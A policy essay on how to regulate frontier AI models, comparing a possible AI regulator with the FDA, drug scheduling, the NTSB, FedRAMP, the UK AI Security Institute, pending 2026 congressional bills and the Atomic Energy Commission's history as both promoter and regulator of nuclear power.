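The usual standard for a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against that of rejecting an effective one, using data on how much harm each disease does, and calculates the best threshold for each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. On these figures, the FDA is far too strict about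 some diseases and somewhat too lax about others. A regulator that used one threshold for every AI model could make the same mistake.

Defenders reply that deadlines, appeals and published reasons can restrain an over-cautious agency. Deadlines have the best evidence, though it is mixed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions, and reviews became much faster.

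*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared later safety problems in drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with those in drugs approved at other times. Once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved near the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

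FDA officials disputed some of the data in a letter to the journal, and the authors defended their finding. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before a deadline. Approvals began to bunch before the deadlines when the deadlines were introduced, which suggests that some reviewers approved drugs they would otherwise have kept studying, though difficult drugs may also both take longer to review and cause more trouble afterwards.

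These deadlines were six months to a year. Under the 2026 executive order, the government has up to 30 days with a model, so an AI regulator would probably be under more pressure. A drug stays off the market if its review misses the target date, whereas under OpenAI's plan for CAISI, a missed deadline could allow the model to be released.

Appeals look less useful for AI than for drugs. A drug company can take a refusal to more senior officials, ask for a hearing and eventually go to court, and its patent will usually still be in force when the appeal ends. A frontier model may be out of date before the first hearing, so an appeal would need to finish within days or weeks to be useful.

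Publishing the reasons for a decision takes little effort, yet the FDA was slow to do it. For decades it kept its refusal letters confidential, so the public learned only what the companies chose to say. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie et al., 2015) examined 61 of these letters and found that the companies' announcements matched only about 14% of the statements in them. The agency began publishing refusal letters in bulk in 2025.

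### Aduhelm

A gatekeeper can also be too lenient, even with no duty to promote anything. In March 2019, Biogen stopped both of its large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, the company later reported that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined more slowly. The other trial still showed no benefit.

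In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to help patients. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on that argument, and three members resigned after the approval.

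In a 2022 report, staff of two House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen within a year. They also criticised the agency for writing the briefing document for its advisory committee jointly with the company. Close contact helps a regulator get good data, but here it had made the reviewers something like partners in the application. Desperate patients were also asking for approval. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

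Keeping promotion out of the agency did not prevent any of this, but it happened largely in the open. The committee voted in public, and its papers included a dissent by the FDA's statistician. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, then made its own judgment and restricted coverage. If the White House approved a frontier model against its testers' advice today, outsiders would have no vote or dissent to read.

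### The bills in Congress

Political demand for such a regulator grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In November, with the companies' voluntary accord in place, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

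The proposals differ most in who could stop a release.

| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a release on safety grounds | Home of the regulator | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Energy | In a Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, and private auditors it licenses | Nobody | Commerce | Discussion draft, never introduced as a whole |
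| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private auditors | The government | Commerce | Before the House, without its former Republican co-leader |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Commerce | Discussion draft, bipartisan |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | The new regulator, by licence | Commerce | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
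| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar) | Department of Artificial Intelligence | The same department | A new department | Introduced in September |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | Nobody | Commerce | Past a House committee in June |

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would grant only part of the power the FDA has. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a public threshold that the Energy Secretary could change only with Congress's approval. Developers would have to join a testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model itself. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

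But the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer could cooperate fully, fail every one and still release the model. In the omecamtiv case, a rule like this would have got the FDA the first trial but not the second. The sponsors may have meant the bill as a first step, since it would give the Energy Department 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no action after its referral to committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

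According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards, but CAISI would regulate indirectly, by licensing private auditors. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence for a serious failure of independence, which gives auditors some reason to resist their clients, but the draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, would have some promotional work too, since it and the Energy Department would lead coalitions to advance American-developed standards abroad.

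Transformer reported in the summer that the draft's limits on state law had left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. In July the draft's sponsors, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, turned its core into the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, called that version "a visibility bill at heart", though it adds an emergency power.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under that bill, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other provisions would take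 18 months to come into force. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising what the administration already does.

The SAFE and MONITOR bills would give the regulator nearly as much power as the FDA has, but both would leave it in the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could block a model while also being responsible for American business. Anyone who thinks a regulator should not also promote the industry it regulates should find this the bills' weakest point. Moving the regulator to the Energy Department would only partly solve the problem, because that department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies.

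Only Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose an entirely new agency, and their proposal, as written, is the closest to an FDA for AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a cabinet-level agency, with a board of scientific advisers, that would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and that development would pause until the agency had written its rules.

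It would also be much more inclined than the FDA to refuse approval from the start. Its first duty would be to enforce a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the department would have few systems it could approve.

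More modest plans would strengthen CAISI without giving it a veto. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced the AI Security and Innovation Act in June. The bill would write CAISI's role into law and commission a study of whether CAISI needs more authority and should leave NIST. A July bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would further separate evaluating models from deciding on their use by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

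None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Its chances may improve a little in the new one, but Trump could still veto any of these proposals.

### Approving a model and choosing its users

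Even a regulator modeled exactly on the FDA would settle only part of the question of who may use a frontier model. When the FDA approves a drug, it decides which uses the drug may be marketed for and what the label must say. Doctors then decide which patients get it. The agency doesn't choose 20 hospitals that may have the drug this month, and it would be strange if it did, because the other hospitals would ask why they were excluded.

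The FDA sometimes restricts who may handle a drug, as it did with thalidomide. The drug caused severe birth defects around 1960, and the agency approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy. Doctors and pharmacies had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. Any doctor who met these strict conditions could prescribe the drug. An AI regulator could likewise publish conditions for early access, such as a secure computer system and a team able to repair the flaws the model finds. The French telephone company in the earlier example could then see whether it qualified, and challenge a refusal.

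One provision of the Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to give access, for security work, to eligible maintainers of critical open-source software, the freely shared code that many other programs rely on. Congress would define the group, and nobody in the White House would need to approve the names. This approach works less well when a model is so dangerous that only a few of the qualified applicants can safely have it. Someone must then choose among them, and a regulator that is good at judging models may know very little about hospitals, banks or telephone networks.

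## The case for an evaluator that reports findings and does not decide

Some people want the evaluator to test a model and report its findings, but leave the decision about who may use the model to someone else. They think an evaluator earns the most trust when it gains nothing from that decision.

If a separate evaluator publishes the risk estimate, an official who wants a model released will find it harder to report a 12% risk as 8%, and will have to argue openly for accepting 12%. Developers may also be more open with testers who can't punish them, because a company that gives a regulator a version of its model without safeguards may be giving it evidence for refusing release.

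Supporters of this view disagree about who should decide instead. Some want another public body to do it, and others would leave the decision to the developer.

### Scientific findings in drug law

American drug law has separated findings from decisions since 1970. The Controlled Substances Act sorts dangerous drugs into five schedules, from Schedule I, which includes heroin, to Schedule V, which includes some cough medicines with codeine. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law enforcement agency in the Justice Department, decides which schedule a drug belongs in. Before it starts that process, it must ask the health department how the drug acts, how dependent people become on it, how much it endangers public health, and whether the government should control it at all. The answers bind the DEA on scientific and medical matters. If the health department recommends against controlling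 the drug, the DEA can't control it.

The health department can therefore veto a restriction, which goes beyond reporting findings. An exact copy of this law would let CAISI stop the government from restricting a model, but not from allowing one to be released.

The health department's findings also bind the DEA less than the statute suggests. In August 2023 the department found that cannabis had an accepted medical use and recommended moving it from Schedule I to Schedule III. The DEA had long applied a stricter test of medical use. In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected that test, but advised that the health department's findings bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins. After that the DEA owes them "significant deference". Attorney General Merrick Garland signed the proposed rule himself, in place of the head of the DEA. The change was still unfinished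 in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to speed it up.

So the finding prevailed over the deciding agency's own test, as the law's designers would have hoped. But two years is far too long to wait for a decision about a frontier model. In an emergency, the DEA can temporarily put a drug in Schedule I after giving the health department 30 days' notice, and it must consider the department's comments but isn't bound by them. Most decisions about frontier models would probably look like emergencies to the people making them.

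An AI version of the law would also have to define a finding. A score of 62 on 100 hacking tasks is clearly a finding, and Congress could make it binding. The 12% risk is harder to classify, because somebody has to estimate who would misuse the model, against whom, and how often they would succeed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes a field with no agreed method for such estimates. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a model that people use for almost anything. If Congress made the testers' 12% binding, the testers would be making much of the decision. But an official bound only by the 62 who wanted a release could still use optimistic assumptions to put the risk at 8%.

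### Recommendations after a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads and water, but it can't write rules, fine airlines or ground aircraft. Congress created it within the Transportation Department in 1967, then made it fully independent in 1975 because the Board often has to ask whether the department's own rules or inspectors contributed to an accident.

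The Board does have the power to gather evidence. Its investigators can enter a crash site, take wreckage away and subpoena records. Its members then vote on the probable cause and issue recommendations. When a recommendation goes to the Transportation Secretary, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, give reasons for any refusal and make the reply public.

The Board says that the companies and agencies that receive its recommendations adopt about four in five of them. The others can go unadopted for decades. The Board began urging railways to install automatic braking systems around 1970, after a collision in Connecticut. Congress did not require the systems until 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

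An AI evaluator would have less public pressure behind it than the Board does. The Board reports on accidents that have killed people, and a minister or an airline that ignores it has to face the victims' families. When an evaluator warns about an unreleased model, there are no victims yet, and if the government keeps the model off the market, nobody will ever know whether the warning was right.

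### FedRAMP and the October proposal

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has vetted cloud services for federal agencies since 2011. Under its traditional process, a company that wants to sell online storage to the government hires an accredited assessor. For moderately sensitive data, the assessor checks more than 300 security controls from a NIST catalogue, tries to break in, and writes up what failed. An official at the agency that wants the service then reads the report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can use the same report to make their own decisions.

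That official has good reason to read carefully, because the agency's own data will sit on the service. An official who picks the first users of a frontier model has less reason to, because a mistake would mostly harm other people.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed adapting FedRAMP to frontier models. Liu reads Executive Order 14409 as letting the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Under Liu's proposal, the Pentagon would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. In the invented example, a centre could check whether the 100 tasks resemble real attacks and whether a threshold of 50 makes sense.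 Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted-partner status, based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A company that runs part of the telephone network could then apply on that basis, even if it had no contacts in the White House.

Liu accepts that an extra assessor costs time and money, but argues that these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the Pentagon's money rather than the developers'. One centre on Liu's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, does its research for the NSA and could end up checking the NSA's benchmark. A laboratory that worked mainly for another department would be a more convincing check.

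### Leaving the decision to the developer

The UK's AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023, tests models, tells developers about the weaknesses it finds, and advises ministers. It can't order a repair or delay a launch, and no other public body makes those decisions, so the developer decides what to do with the findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which makes it easier for others to repeat a test. Several other national institutes use it.

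Before Gold Eagle, American developers also chose their own first users, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Anthropic began Glasswing in April 2026, when it judged its Mythos model too good at hacking for a general release. Its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

A developer is in some ways well placed to decide who may use its model. It knows the model better than anyone, can see how customers use it, and can close the accounts of those who misuse it. OpenAI wants to keep that decision. Sam Altman told employees in June that the limited launch of GPT-5.6 was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

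When David Sacks warned in July about losing the AI race, he was objecting to slow government control. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that prompted his warning, came out only about six weeks after Fable 5. According to ChinaTechNews, it beat the American models on at least one independent benchmark.

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Once people have copies, nobody can limit its use to approved users or take it back. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

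Any restriction on a closed model therefore gives defenders only a few months, whoever imposes it. Hospitals and banks can use those months to repair their software, but the delay helps much less if officials take half of it to choose which hospitals and banks get access. This is a good argument for deciding quickly, and developers can probably decide faster than a committee of agencies, but it doesn't show that developers will decide well.

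A developer collects the revenue from a release while most of the harm falls on other people, so it will tend to accept too much risk, like the trade ministry in the earlier calculation. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation weaken that tendency but probably don't remove it.

A developer that chooses who may use its model has another conflict of interest. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and both were in Glasswing. They also run much of the world's cloud computing, so a neutral official might well have picked them too. An outsider can't easily tell whether their investments or their cloud businesses counted for more. The start-up in the invented example would have more reason to worry, because it competes with the developer, and no developer wants to give a rival a few weeks' head start, however good the rival's plans for fixing software are.

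### Private evaluators

A developer that makes the final decision could at least submit to outside testing. Several states and members of Congress favour independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to check whether an AI system meets set safety criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that these bodies should only report findings. Each finding would cover one version of a system in one kind of use. Lawmakers, not evaluators, would decide which risks deserve regulation.

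Developers largely control which outsiders test their models, what they test, who pays and what the public sees. Kalkar and colleagues cite evidence that developers have limited what evaluators could see and set very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's. Disagreements over what the evaluators may publish have already begun.

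State laws have only started to change this. California passed a law in September that lets evaluators earn an official designation, but it doesn't require developers to use a designated evaluator. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five organisations. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

None of this stops a developer from hiring the evaluator it finds easiest to deal with. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, separate from Gold Eagle, that would accredit auditors, pay them from an industry fee, and assign one to each audit. Auditors could then report bad news without losing a client. But the fee would be voluntary, so a company that expected a harsh audit could stay out unless Congress or its customers gave it a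 reason to join.

### September 2026

An evaluator without power depends on other people's goodwill, which it can lose quickly. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had released a model without doing so. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra model that week.

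On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

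The administration's reasons for the request varied. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. If so, either American agencies had already finished with Astra when the institute tested it, or somebody made an exception. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The concern is reasonable, because a model that can find holes in American government software can find them for a foreign tester too. But it justifies only a short delay, and the institute could not insist on a date.

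Neither reason concerned the quality of the institute's work. The institute had built three years of trust with the developers, but it lost early access because another government asked them to withhold it.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news from Reuters, which had not yet heard back from the White House or either company. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately built way in. Both Astra models broke in. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help. So cooperation has resumed with at least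 one company, though it's unclear from the paper whether the tests took place before release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access and should develop other work. They suggest, among other things, that it help British firms that test AI become trusted suppliers in an industry that a government plan estimates could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit. This could make the institute less independent, because an evaluator responsible for the growth of the testing industry would gain from any decision that required more tests.

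### A right to test and a duty to answer

Supporters of an evaluator that only reports would answer these objections by giving it a legal right to access the models and requiring whoever decides to respond publicly to its findings. The transport safety board has similar arrangements. It can subpoena evidence, and the Secretary of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

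Britain has been slow to provide the right of access. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that an earlier government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, though the aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* that the country still had no legal framework for frontier AI safety. It listed the lack of a statutory power to obtain models among ten gaps in the British system.

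A British right of access would have been of limited help in September. The committee points out that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Anthropic and OpenAI both have offices and customers in Britain, so Parliament could penalise refusal. But complying would mean defying the White House, and the companies could avoid the choice by launching later in Britain. An American right of access for CAISI would be much stronger, because both companies are based there and no foreign government could easily overrule it.

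The duty to answer addresses the risk that people ignore the evaluator. After the June ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it would have required the Commerce Secretary to explain how CAISI's test results supported the ban. A 90-day deadline would be useless for a ban that lasted 18 days, so the answer would have to come within days, and an urgent ban might have to take effect before the answer is published. The duty could also apply to developers. A company that released a model against the evaluator's advice would have to publish that advice and its reasons for rejecting it.

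The decider cannot publish a full reply to a finding that must stay secret, such as one that explains how to break into a bank. It could still publish the conclusion, the evaluator's level of confidence and its reasons for disagreeing, and send the details to members of Congress with access to classified information. This would be weaker than the transport safety system, where any reader can compare the recommendation with the reply.

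Some critics think that even a well-protected evaluator is not enough. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, objects that the institute would have no power to respond if it discovered a serious risk. The Commons committee makes a similar point about cases where the institute and a company disagree on whether a model is safe, and it lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model among the ten gaps it identifies. It wants the institute to keep advising but thinks a government that answers to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable, which would leave neither the evaluator nor the developer with the final decision.

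## What happened when the Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power

Historians have read the minutes of the meetings where the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made its decisions, so we can see how its dual mandate affected particular cases.

The fullest accounts of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as both promoter and regulator are by historians at its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They might be inclined to think the old arrangement was a mistake, since their employer exists because Congress ended it. But they say the NRC did not restrict their research or conclusions, and they give the AEC a good deal of credit.

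### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly. Only the government could own fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors. Five commissioners appointed by the president ran the new AEC, and their main job was to make weapons. The Act mentioned peaceful uses, but it did not let companies develop them commercially.

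By 1954 Congress wanted companies to build nuclear power stations. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that forecasts showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity, and that officials were more worried about falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and thought that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of power would drift towards it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private reactors under licence. It directed the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in peaceful nuclear energy and to write rules protecting public health and safety. The AEC also kept its weapons work.

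Having one agency promote and regulate nuclear power made practical sense because nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors. The AEC made this argument in 1956, when Senator Clinton Anderson asked whether a separate agency should do the regulating. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the reply drafted by Harold Price, the head of licensing, and William Mitchell, the general counsel. Price and Mitchell argued that good engineers would not join a purely regulatory agency, where they would lose daily contact with the laboratories, and that a single body should weigh safety against the industry's growth. Defenders of a single AI authority now make much the same two arguments. Anderson's staff agreed with the AEC for the time being, but expected its case to weaken once nuclear power was commercial.

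A company needed the AEC's approval twice, first to build a plant and then to operate it. The AEC issued a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely at the proposed site. When the plant was finished, the AEC decided whether to grant an operating licence. AEC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, both reviewed each application before the commissioners voted.

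Congress supervised the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose eighteen members had more power over the agency than an ordinary committee would have. But the committee also wanted reactors quickly. In 1956 its Democrats backed a bill that would have ordered the AEC to build six reactors, and it narrowly failed. So the AEC's main overseer reinforced the agency's duty to promote nuclear power. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

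In 1961 the AEC divided its staff. A director of regulation took over licensing, and the general manager kept the laboratories, weapons and reactor development. Two years later the regulators moved to a different site. But the same five commissioners still oversaw both groups, and the developers kept control of most safety research.

### The Fermi 1 permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It would be a fast breeder, a type that makes at least as much fuel as it burns. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The government had run only a small experimental breeder, whose core had partly melted in a test two months earlier.

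On 6 June the safety advisers told the AEC's general manager that there was too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. They also doubted that the necessary experiments would be finished before the planned opening. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led their subcommittee on the reactor, wrote that new technologies always bring "serious surprises", some in "matters of apparently trivial detail". He thought a prototype was the best protection. He also thought the advisers should be cautious and leave the Commission to decide how much risk the project's importance to the country justified.

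Price gave the company a copy of the warning in mid-June. The public found out by accident. On 28 June Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, was under attack in a House hearing for the slow progress of private reactors. He replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there, although his agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray read out the advisers' conclusions, partly to argue for more research money.

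Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked for the whole letter. The AEC offered it on the understanding that he would keep it "administratively confidential", and he sent it back. Michigan's governor also asked for the letter, and the AEC refused. Its officials argued that advisers would be less candid if their letters became public. That was a reasonable worry, but it did not explain why the AEC let the applicant read a letter it withheld from the governor. In October the AEC admitted that its request for confidentiality had been a mistake and released the letter.

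The Atomic Energy Commission's staff were more optimistic than its advisers and noted that the company had promised to do the tests. In early August the commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but that waiting "might delay a very important program".

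Evidence of this kind is rarely more direct. A commission responsible only for safety would have had no programme of its own to keep on schedule, so it would probably have waited for results from a larger experimental breeder, which the AEC planned to start in 1959. Still, the majority thought the problems would be solved before the reactor ran. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the advisers, told his colleagues that the permit was "temporarily a happy solution" as long as the experiments were done.

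Three trade unions with many members near the site then demanded a hearing. They had political motives as well as safety concerns, since they preferred public power to private. The AEC had to both defend its decision and judge the case, and its control over the field gave it a large advantage. In December Price told AEC employees not to testify voluntarily except on the agency's behalf, and warned its consultants that testifying might expose them to prosecution under conflict-of-interest laws. The general manager later narrowed this warning, but no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions. The unions also asked for 73 classified documents. The company had permits for access to such material, while most of the unions' lawyers had no security clearance and refused to apply for one. The AEC denied the request but then declassified 58 of the documents in whole or in part.

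The Commission upheld its own permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, while construction continued. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal, holding that the Commission had to find that a reactor could operate safely before letting anyone build it. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling seven to two in June 1961. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the 1954 Act let the Commission put off a definitive finding on safety until it considered the operating licence. The Court did not rule on whether the reactor was safe. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, writing that once a company has spent millions, the momentum "is on the side of the applicant".

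Fermi 1 started in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. The designers had added the piece late, as a safety measure, so this was the kind of surprise Brooks had expected. Nobody was hurt. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

Congress, meanwhile, had passed a law in 1957 that gave the safety advisers a statutory role, made their reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

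### WASH-740 and its unpublished update

Private insurers would insure a reactor for up to $60 million. The companies building reactors thought this far too little for a serious accident, and General Electric said it would stop work on one plant unless the government added more coverage. In July 1956 Anderson asked the AEC to estimate the damage an accident could do.

Price and his deputy planned a study of a typical but imaginary reactor. Researchers would estimate how much radioactive material escaped, where the wind carried it, and what it did to people, buildings and farmland. The two men admitted that on many points the researchers could "do little more than make intelligent guesses" from existing information. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which the AEC owned, did most of the work.

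In March 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its report number, WASH-740. It estimated that the worst accident would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, and called an accident on that scale extremely unlikely. That August Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers. The total was 8% of the worst-case property damage. Walker and Wellock say that Anderson chose the $500 million "rather arbitrarily", to avoid giving the industry unlimited government cover.

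An agency with a duty to promote nuclear power published a frightening estimate of the harm it could do. Anderson had asked for the estimate, but in this case publishing it also served the agency's duty to promote, because it helped to show why the industry needed the government's insurance.

In 1964 and 1965, Brookhaven National Laboratory worked on an update to its 1957 study of reactor accidents, which the AEC had requested before Congress renewed the nuclear industry's accident insurance. Officials hoped that better safety systems would lower the estimates of harm. But utilities were now planning reactors about six times as powerful as the hypothetical one in the 1957 study, and the researchers could not rule out a failure of the containment building. Their worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths, and the contaminated area might be as large as Pennsylvania.

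The AEC did not publish the update. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 study had estimated, but he gave no figures and stressed how unlikely an accident was. Congress renewed the insurance that year. The AEC released the working papers only in 1973, when critics threatened to sue for them.

One argument for withholding the figures was that a worst case can mislead without a probability, and nobody then had a good way to estimate one. But that was also true in 1957, when the AEC published its earlier estimates. The Joint Committee knew that the damage estimates had gone up, and it supported nuclear power so strongly that it would probably have renewed the insurance whatever the figures were. The secrecy mattered more to people who lived near proposed plants. The AEC was discouraging reactors inside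 cities but accepting them in suburbs, and residents had to argue about those sites without the government's latest estimate of the danger.

### The emergency cooling tests

Utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic credit the 1954 framework for America's success in nuclear power, but General Electric and Westinghouse also contributed a lot to the boom by selling complete plants at fixed prices, which lost them hundreds of millions of dollars. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. The reactors were also much bigger than any that utilities had run before.

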